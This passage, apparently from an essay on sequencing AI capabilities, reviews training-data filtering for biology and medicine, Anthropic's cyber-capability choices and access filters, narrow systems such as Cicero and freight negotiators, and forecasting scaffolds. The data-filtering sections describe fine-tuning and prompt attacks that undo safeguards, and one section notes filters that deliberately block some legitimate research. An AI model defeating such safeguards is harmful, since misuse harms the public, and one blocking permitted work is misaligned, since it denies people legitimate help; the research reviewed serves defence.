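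Commercial developers also train on many subjects together. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six subjects did about as well on each one as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better, although the mixed model was trained on six times as many examples in total. If that holds for larger models, a developer that trains for forecasting can add programming or biology without making the forecasts worse. A developer that chose to leave those subjects out would then give up ability in them without getting better forecasts, and its competitors would have little reason to do the same.

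## Withheld data and restricted access

A model might pick up a dangerous subject that its developer left out of training as it gets better at everything else. Experiments on small models suggest that developers can prevent this for factual knowledge, such as the properties of particular pathogens. Cyber skills are harder to withhold because a model learns much of what it needs from ordinary programming.

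### Removing hazardous biology before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text that excluded most of the material relevant to biological weapons.

The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept those with fewer than two. This step took very little computing power and cleared more than 90% of the collection. The stricter version of the filter removed all the other documents. The milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and every model trained on the same total amount of text.

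The effect was hard to measure because models can beat chance on WMDP, the usual test of weapons-relevant knowledge, without having that knowledge. A model that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, so some of the high WMDP scores of other models may reflect good guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the four options side by side.

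The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

Since the models had the same design and amount of training, the result shows that hazardous knowledge doesn't have to rise with general ability. But the models were weak even for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions, and they didn't turn any models into chatbots or agents.

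### How long the gap lasts

MacAskill worries that outsiders could turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Some of these added safeguards in the study failed even after training on harmless encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

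O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training documents, since WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on data and questions that are fairly harmless. If so, filtering protects best against the recovery of information that is already scarce.

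The gap closes much faster when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

This weakness matters less if the document is easy to find, because a person could read it without the model's help. A company could even use the weakness to its advantage by keeping sensitive papers in a separate database and opening it only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The same model would then have more information to draw on when working for them than for other users.

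O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information by having another model rewrite the hazardous documents with mistakes. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Throwing out whole documents is wasteful, because a long article on farming may contain only one paragraph about a dangerous disease. It can also miss passages in the documents that are kept. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted on English web pages.

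Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too few for a meaningful test of dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. The more effective version of their method replaced each medical token with a blank and did not train the model to predict the missing token.

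The paper's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, which the paper describes as a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their results held up in the humanities and in other sciences, apart from a slight drop in biology. They also gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions, though the paper gives two figures for the drop, tenfold and up to twentyfold. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

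The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging for sequencing because the filtered models fell further behind in medicine as they improved elsewhere. If developers' effective computing power grows tenfold every year, a 7,000-fold slowdown would put a filtered model almost four years behind an unfiltered one in medicine, and a 30-fold slowdown about a year and a half behind.

Those delays are far longer than the few months that Forethought thinks could be enough, but it isn't safe to expect them from a leading commercial model. The slowdown was measured by how well very small models predict text, and a much more capable model might work out some of what is missing. Larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover the lost ability. Even so, undoing token removal in the largest model took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method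 for removing knowledge after training.

Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. This is surprising, because a model that knows no medicine might be expected to be bad at recognising medical questions. However, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer that filtered out a whole subject would struggle to allow one branch of it and refuse another.

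### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Anyone can download Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers filtered the training data to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, other animals and plants.

A genome model may infer something about viruses excluded from its training data from other genomes, since living things share a lot of their biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore tests whether the exclusion holds by measuring how well Evo 2 can model the missing sequences, predict the effects of mutations, and predict how harmful a virus is, before and after further training. A model could fail one of these tests and pass another, so a single score for "knowledge of viruses" might be falsely reassuring.

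Making the model bigger seems to do little to make up for the missing data. In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, the 1-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 gets a match score of 26.9 on short gene sequences, and the 40-billion-parameter version gets 27.3. We would expect this if the missing data were the main obstacle. But an older model, Evo 1.5, scores 26.8, and the results would look much the same if the task were just hard for every model of this kind.

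### Why facts are easier to withhold than skills

Filtering data works well for a fact that can't be worked out from other knowledge, such as a person's phone number, because removing the few documents that contain the fact removes it. The answer to 17 × 23 is different, because anyone who knows how to multiply can work it out without having seen it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why filtering worked for them and not for others. In two earlier studies, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on any particular fact.

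That work did not cover skills such as programming, but these probably belong in the same category as multiplication. Finding a security flaw involves following data through a program and noticing where the programmer assumed something that isn't always true. A model practises this whenever it fixes an ordinary bug, so a developer could delete every article about hacking from the training data and still end up with a model that is good at hacking.

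Biology requires a good deal of both knowledge and reasoning. Maths training can help a model use the science it already knows, but a model with no knowledge of dangerous pathogens would have less to use. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data might therefore prevent some of the harmful transfer from reasoning practice, which would make it a useful complement to targeted training. This is only an inference, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train their filtered models to reason.

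Filtering also makes a model less useful for coordination. A model that knows nothing about pathogens will be worse at forecasting epidemics, and it would make a poor adviser on a treaty that bans biological weapons. Giving it the relevant documents when it needs them would help, as long as somebody controls who can provide them.

### Claude without cyber training

The best evidence on holding back cyber skills comes from Anthropic's commercial models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It did not say how or report a measurement of the effect.

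The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded from Anthropic's safety report that Opus 4.7 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, although it was more capable overall. This is roughly the result we would expect if Anthropic's effort to limit the model's cyber ability during training had worked. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much that effort contributed, because they can't compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained in the normal way.

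General improvements may also have made the model more useful for security work regardless. XBOW, a company that runs automated attacks to test its customers' defences, told Anthropic that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5% on a vision test, compared with 54.5% for Opus 4.6. XBOW said this let it use the model for a whole class of work that it couldn't before. This is a customer's testimonial, but it illustrates the problem, since few people would think of vision as a cyber skill.

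Anthropic took a simpler approach with later models by not training them on cyber tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that neither Opus 5 nor its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was trained on these tasks. Opus 5 "nevertheless improved substantially" at them, which the company attributes to greater general capability. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Mythos 5 is the company's strongest model for cyber tasks.

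| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox code | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is nearly six times as likely as Opus 4.8 to produce a working exploit for the Firefox code, without deliberate cyber training. If general progress alone can produce this gain, leaving out cyber training delays the skill but doesn't prevent it.

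Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws and is comparable on many general tests, but is well behind at writing exploits. Leaving out cyber training may therefore have lengthened the period in which models help defenders more than attackers. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

The gap also nearly disappears on AISI's tests, where Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at taking over small simulated networks. An early version of Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack, in 8 of 10 attempts. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, so on that test a model without cyber training was only about three months behind Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it.

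### Restricting who can use a skill

A developer that can't keep a skill out of a model can still limit who can use that skill. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, passes riskier questions about cyber, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, which isn't capable enough to carry out the dangerous requests.

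Anthropic restricted Opus 5 more selectively. Anyone can ask it to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Filters block the same search in compiled programs, which have been converted into machine code, because attackers often don't have the source code. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks removed. Anthropic expects these filters to interrupt users about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

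Rules like these can give defenders a skill before attackers, even when the model has learned both attack and defense. But they also hinder legitimate work. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the filters on Fable 5 were deliberately cautious and would catch some real scientific and security research.

Withholding data and restricting access work only as long as the filters work and the weights stay secret. Rathi and Radford point out that people have repeatedly found cheap ways around filters of this kind. Competitors may also catch up. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download and change, were six to twelve months behind closed ones. If the gap is still about that size, restricting access to one company's model gives defenders a head start of less than a year, unless the makers of open models hold back the same skill.

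The public version also improves in the meantime. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic made it the fallback for biology questions that Fable 5 won't answer, replacing Opus 4.8. The fallback is still weaker than the best model.

### Data that nobody chose to withhold

Some information is missing from training data even though no AI developer chose to exclude it. Governments classify the details of nuclear weapons, for example, so a model can't learn them from the open web. Secrecy slows the development of nuclear weapons skills a good deal and cyber skills much less, since so much of the world's code is public. It also holds back forecasting. An intelligence agency may know that a neighbouring army is moving fuel and field hospitals to the border, while a model relying on news reports has only the official denials.

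The need for tacit skill mainly slows the development of biological weapons, and a lack of it may have held back some of the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and judges that Opus 5 can't yet replace that expertise. Diplomats also have tacit skills, such as telling a final refusal from a tactical one, but a model can advise a diplomat without having them. Making a biological weapon still requires somebody to do the laboratory work.

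Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for bargaining. The public can read a treaty, but rarely the instructions that told each side's negotiators what they could accept. Without those, a model has no reliable way to distinguish a generous concession from one that was authorized from the start. The public record can also be misleading. The American promise to remove missiles from Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis stayed secret for years, so a model trained on newspaper reports from the time would have learned that the Soviet Union simply backed down.

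The last bottleneck is feedback, where cyber skills have a clear advantage. In ExploitBench, another test Anthropic used, a program automatically checks how far each attempted exploit got. Training can use the same kind of check, so a model can practise constantly without touching a real network. This gives it no practice against alert human defenders, but it can learn a great deal before it meets any. Feedback in laboratory biology is far slower, because cells take days to grow and experiments fail for unclear reasons.

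Developers can train forecasting models on thousands of past events, but they would have to wait until 2045 to confirm a forecast that a treaty will survive until then. Bargaining models can easily practise against each other, but they may learn to beat other models without learning how ministers negotiate. To get real feedback, developers would need governments to use the models in actual negotiations and report the results.

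Cyber skills face the fewest of these obstacles, which may be part of why they have moved ahead of general capability. Biological skills face more, and bargaining probably faces more than forecasting.

People who want better coordination tools can remove some of the obstacles themselves. A foreign ministry could give a model its own archives on a secure computer by putting the documents in the prompt. Forecasters can buy some of the data they lack, as Mantic does. A terrorist group has no archive of weapons research to give a model, but a state with a weapons programme does, and could supply it just as easily as the ministry could supply its own.

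## Narrow systems built for one task

A developer can also avoid dangerous skills by not building a general model. Chess programs beat every human player but can't write a sentence, so one skill can reach a very high level on its own. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observes that several of AI's "grand challenges" were solved by systems far less general than people had expected.

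Narrow systems such as chess programs show that an AI can have one skill without having others. They don't show how many skills can be separated in this way, or whether forecasting or treaty-making is among them.

### What made AlphaGo and AlphaFold possible

AlphaGo's task was unusually well suited to a narrow system. The rules of Go define a win exactly, which gives training a precise target. A Go program can play against itself to produce as many practice games as its developers want. It also chooses from only a few hundred possible moves each turn.

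AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical units. In a blind competition in 2020, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Laboratories had spent decades working out and publishing well over 100,000 protein structures, so AlphaFold could learn by comparing its predictions with measured shapes, though not by playing against itself.

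Forecasting has some of the same advantages. The Brier score is a precise target, and the answer is a single probability. But nobody can generate new elections by self-play, and the relevant evidence could be about anything from grain prices to a minister's health. Treaty negotiation is even harder because it has neither a precise target nor a limited set of moves.

### How Cicero negotiated

Meta's Cicero (2022) is probably the closest thing to a narrow system for diplomacy. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers just before the First World War. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone moves at once. Promises aren't binding, but players usually need each other's help to gain territory.

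Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why self-play alone wasn't enough for Diplomacy. In two-player games such as chess and poker, a program can become almost unbeatable by practising against itself. When players can also cooperate, copies of a program may settle on habits that make no sense to people. An earlier program was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans because it didn't follow their norms.

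Cicero therefore learned from people too. Meta had records of 125,261 games from a Diplomacy website, including nearly 13 million messages between players. A planning engine predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then wrote messages to fit the plan.

To predict a move, the engine combined what people usually do in that situation, given the conversation so far, with what would benefit the player. In simplified form, it gave each move a weight:

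weight = human probability × e^(value of the move ÷ λ)

Dividing each weight by the total gives the predicted probabilities. A larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human habits. Suppose people in an ally's position keep their promise 80% of the time, and betrayal would be worth 1 point more to the ally. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 for keeping the promise and 0.2 × e, or 0.54, for betrayal. The predicted chance of betrayal is 0.54 ÷ 1.34, or 40%. It would be 22% with λ = 10, close to the human rate of 20%, and 65% with λ = 0.5. Meta used the same approach during self-play to keep Cicero's strategy compatible with human players.

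The language model had learned to write messages that matched a given set of moves. Given a plan to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's support, for example, it might write a polite request for that support. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Before filtering, experts rated 37% of the messages as high quality, compared with 21% when the model was given neither the plan nor the board position.

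Cicero then played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure made its mistakes look more human.

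Cicero's language model was small for 2022, and much smaller than the two-year-old GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Strong play in Diplomacy, a negotiation game, therefore didn't require a strong general model. Cicero still depended on some general training, because its language model was trained on ordinary internet text before any Diplomacy data.

### Tactics and persuasion

A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics. For the study, people played 24 games knowing that some of their opponents were Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if all players had been equally good. Cicero also ended with more territory, on average, than people playing the same country.

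In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played each other, and only some of them could send messages. The most useful form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), with a margin of error that included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres. These results provide no evidence that Cicero's strength came from its dialogue, though talking may matter more in games with people.

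Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion by asking people for their planned moves before each round of negotiation and comparing these with the moves they made. People's attempts to persuade each other succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's attempts to persuade people.

Cicero's honesty didn't earn it much trust either. People thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although an automatic check found that Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. The comparison is rough because only about half of the broken commitments the check flagged were real. Still, a government that used an honest AI negotiator could easily be distrusted too.

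Cicero is therefore good evidence that strategic planning can develop separately from general ability, but much weaker evidence that persuasion or trust-building can. Models also no longer need special training to play the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any large language model play full Diplomacy, including the negotiations.

### A tournament of freight negotiators

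The more recent *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow negotiators directly with language models in a simulated market, where shippers need goods moved and carriers offer to move them. Each shipper negotiates a price with every carrier at the same time, over at most 12 turns. A matching program then pairs them up, favouring carriers that charge less and shippers that pay more. A negotiator can therefore do badly by agreeing to a poor price or by ending up with no partner.

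The researchers built nine negotiating engines, ranging from fixed rules to small neural networks. One of the strongest, OPT2, starts by placing each price on a scale from 0 (the worst deal it may accept) to 1 (its target). Suppose a carrier's limits are $1,850 and $2,150. A price of $2,000 is worth 0.5 and a price of $2,090 is worth 0.8. If the shipper would accept $2,000 with a probability of 60%, and continuing to negotiate is worth 0.3, then the expected value of offering $2,000 is:

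0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

If the chance of acceptance at $2,090 is only 20%, that offer is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.40, so the engine offers $2,000. OPT2 estimates the chance of acceptance by fitting a line to the other side's previous offers. Another strong engine, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers and has a separate rule for when to accept.

The researchers then tested nine language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in both roles, against OPT2, ML2 and the simplest rule-based engine. Against OPT2 and ML2, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. The table shows average results for the three engines and four of the models. A carrier's margin is the agreed price minus the normal price for the route.

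| Negotiator | Margin as carrier | Profit as shipper |
|---|---|---|
| ML2 | $69 | $1,118 |
| OPT2 | $64 | $1,149 |
| Simple rules | −$61 | $1,163 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | $25 | $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | −$21 | $909 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −$113 | $549 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −$136 | $407 |

The larger Llama and Qwen models did much better than the smaller ones. The largest Llama model had the highest average profit of any shipper, although the lead could be due to chance. None of the nine was a frontier model, and all date from early 2025 or before. The experiment therefore can't show whether a purpose-built engine would beat a leading model from 2026.

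Up to four of the 32 losses also have little to do with bargaining. The largest DeepSeek model ran so slowly on the researchers' single graphics card that it usually missed the 90-second limit, and it found a partner on only 2.5% of days. The researchers gave each language model one prompt and did not try to improve it. All four work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated negotiation software, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. They have published their code and data.

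The engines also had weaknesses. In the main tournament, OPT2 and ML2 were among the best carriers in a balanced market, but they came seventh and eighth out of nine as shippers. Another engine, trained by reinforcement learning in one-to-one negotiations, found a partner 62% of the time as a carrier in the balanced market but only 16% when shippers were scarce. It had never practised against rivals for the same customer, and a narrow system can fail badly in conditions its training didn't cover.

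These engines are attractive for sequencing because making them better at freight does not make them more capable with pathogens or computer networks. But they negotiate only over price, so two governments would have to settle most of a treaty's difficult questions before they could hand it to such an engine.

### Biological design tools

Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Biological design tools learn from biological data to predict or propose things such as proteins and DNA sequences. Researchers use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but some could also help design something harmful, even without general ability. Evo 2, for example, can't hold a conversation, but its developers left certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution.

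In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the part of a drug-discovery program that steered it away from toxic molecules. Within six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. Nobody made any of the molecules, and producing a weapon takes much more than a list of candidates. But the case shows how easily a helpful narrow system can become harmful when its objective changes.

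Narrow systems may even favour weapons over coordination. A program can optimise how strongly a molecule binds to a protein because that can be measured, but there is no comparable measure for the quality of a peace agreement. A world that relied on narrow systems could therefore get better tools for designing weapons long before it got better treaties.

Biological design tools are also a problem for MacAskill's proposal. His international project would have a monopoly only on training that is both dangerous and above a computing threshold, and a small specialised tool might well fall below that threshold. These tools take expertise to use, but a general model could supply some of it, so the two together may be more dangerous than either alone.

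### General models overtaking specialised ones

A narrow system is also useful for sequencing only while it outperforms general models. In chess and poker, dedicated programs still beat language models comfortably. On tasks that depend on language and broad knowledge, general models have often matched or overtaken specialised ones.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can reason about real experiments using images and background information. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, while the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview, scored 29.0%, higher than several mid-range general models. The models also differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that familiarity with scientific terms and facts is not enough for this kind of work.

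*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) offers a closer comparison. Its developers trained a very large general model on the same biological information as a specialised model called Biology-Instruction. The general model scored 72.7 on a protein function task, compared with 19.8 for the specialised model, and 78.1 on a protein fluorescence task, compared with 2.6. These are the developers' own figures, and they had rewritten the data in more fluent language for their model. The comparison doesn't include dedicated tools such as AlphaFold.

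If the result holds more widely, sequencing AI by domain would be harder. A government that wanted the best treaty adviser might have to start with the most capable general model, which would also have dangerous skills. Someone who wanted the best biology model might have to start with the same general model.

The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), a test of how well models can assess biomedical research papers, found that some specialised models did about as well as the general models they came from and several did worse. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that, before any further training, specialised models were better at answering questions about medical images. After modest extra training, however, general models matched or beat the best specialised model on most sets of questions. They also did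 better on kinds of medical question that the extra training hadn't covered.

Specialisation can give a model a head start in medicine, but others may be able to catch up cheaply. Forecasting looks similar, given Astral Codex Ten's estimate that general models are about six months behind specialised systems. That lead could still be useful if governments were ready to act on the forecasts as soon as the specialised systems became good enough.

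### Drexler's theory of AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gave a reason to expect capabilities to remain divided. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many task-focused systems together can do everything that a general intelligence could, as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with a mind and goals of its own. One service might translate documents and another might design bridges. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding without any one system having to do everything.

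If Drexler is right, sequencing means choosing which services to build first. A government could commission one that looks for mutually beneficial treaty terms without commissioning one that designs pathogens. But Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors. A service that builds other services might produce a weapons tool as readily as a treaty tool, which is close to MacAskill's reason for worrying most about automated AI research.

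*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply written more than four years later, objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks. According to the reply, the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. With foundation models, most of the training is shared across tasks, and developers specialise the models afterwards.

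Drexler largely accepts this in his update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology now provides translation, programming, medical answers and much else. He still thinks the framework fits. Developers adapt general models to particular tasks with fine-tuning and prompts, which makes them cheaper and more reliable. He argues that generality makes specialisation easier.

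The case for narrow systems is stronger for safety than for sequencing. A company can give a treaty service a narrow job, limit the information it receives and check its answers, which may make it safer. But if the company built the service by adapting a general model, the knowledge needed to design weapons may already be in the weights. The treaty service and a weapons service would then be two uses of the same model, and the next general model would probably improve both.

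## Scaffolding, retrieval and ensembles

A company can turn a general model into a forecasting service without training it, by writing a scaffold that has the model search for evidence, keeps notes on the results, runs the model several times and adjusts the final probability. Most of the best AI forecasters of 2026 work roughly this way, and they are probably six months to a year ahead of the plain models inside them. But scaffolds also help with other work, including attacks on computer networks.

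### One question from start to finish

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents (copies of the model that work on parts of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement between these forecasts is only weak evidence that they are right, since they may be based on the same facts. The low cost is more clearly impressive, since a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times.

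Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting system in which a model receives a question, along with the market price if there is one. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a page or fetching a set of statistics. It then updates a "belief state", a short note with a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The open questions help it choose the next search. It must submit a probability after at most ten steps.

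Murphy tested the system on past events, so the search tool had to hide anything published after the forecast date. A second model removed results that revealed later information, but an audit still found such information in 1.5% of the remaining results.

President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the "Gulf of America", and one question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the new name before July 2025. In one run, the model's estimate started at 50% and dropped to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate rose to 65% after it found that Google Maps had changed its label, and several more searches found nothing decisive. The model submitted 28%, because WorldAtlas seemed to use fixed map images that somebody would have to edit by hand. The website did not make the change in time.

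The other four runs missed the point about fixed images, and the average of all five was 57%. This average was a worse forecast than the best run's, but the system could not have identified the best run beforehand.

These systems probably have their clearest advantage over people in search. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But agents still can't open some web pages that people can read easily.

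Using several sources may help more than finding the best one. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots' scores in an autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament correlated at 0.42 with the number of research services they used, and that no single search service was consistently better than the others. Developers who add more sources may also be more careful in general, so the correlation doesn't show that the sources caused the better scores.

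### Averaging three forecasts

Suppose three runs of a model give a 50%, 70% and 90% chance that a coalition government will collapse this year, and it does. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast is 70%, and it scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.027 is no accident, because for any set of forecasts:

score of the average forecast = average score − spread of the forecasts

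The spread is the mean squared distance from the average forecast, here (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) ÷ 3, or 0.027. If the government survives, the individual scores average 0.517 and the average forecast scores 0.49, which is again 0.027 better. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, although it can score worse than the best of them. If all the forecasts are the same, averaging doesn't improve the score.

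Different AI models make similar mistakes, which limits the benefit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between their errors at 0.77. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent forecasts that would reduce random error by as much as n correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three models, this is 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. The paper gives 1.3, but that is the upper limit for any number of models at this correlation. Consulting three models is therefore not much better than consulting one.

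It therefore helps to include a model that makes unusual mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament to look for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models, in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They work at Mantic, the London company whose forecasting model appeared among the training experiments. The best combination took two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

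Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the ensemble lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues give no margins of error, and they chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the figures may be too high. Still, a government that relied on one company's models would probably lose some accuracy.

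Some systems also have models from different companies debate a question. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, discussion improves accuracy among different models but not among copies of the same model. Giving the models different evidence also discourages them from simply agreeing with each other.

Adding more forecasters stops helping once the new ones are much worse than the rest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots with ten professional forecasters, using a score where 0 means equal accuracy and a negative number means the professionals did better. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08.

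### Correcting overconfidence

The last step is calibration, which corrects a model's habit of being too confident or too cautious. A common method is Platt scaling. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and adjusts them:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The developer chooses a and b to fit past questions. If events that a model rated at 90% happened only 80% of the time, setting a to 0.63 and b to 0 would turn 90% into 80%, and 70% into 63%. The adjustment needs no new evidence about any of the events.

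Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Murphy found no clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have needed less correction. Many tournament winners also cap their forecasts so that the bot never answers close to 0% or 100%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than the Brier score does, so one misread question can cancel a whole season's gains.

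### What each part adds

Murphy's most useful experiment removed the belief state and kept everything else, including search and the averaging of five runs. The scores cover about 400 questions from ForecastBench and are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

| Model | Score without belief state | Change with belief state (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) |
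| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

Structured notes helped both Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions, where the evidence is usually messier than in a table of statistics. They did not help GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why. GPT-5.4 may already track evidence well enough without them. If so, later models may also need less such help.

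An earlier version of the paper, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), reported much larger gains for the open model Kimi K2.5. The current version omits those results. Without the belief state, Kimi had submitted a forecast on only 6.2% of attempts at market questions, and Murphy had counted each missing forecast as 50%, so the scaffold had mostly helped Kimi to give an answer at all.

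The earlier title is also a little misleading, because Murphy's model reads the evidence and writes down a new probability without calculating it using Bayes' rule. That rule multiplies the old odds by a ratio, which is how likely the new evidence would be if the event were going to happen, divided by how likely it would be otherwise. Murphy tried the explicit calculation on 80 questions, with a model estimating the ratios, and the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the informal method.

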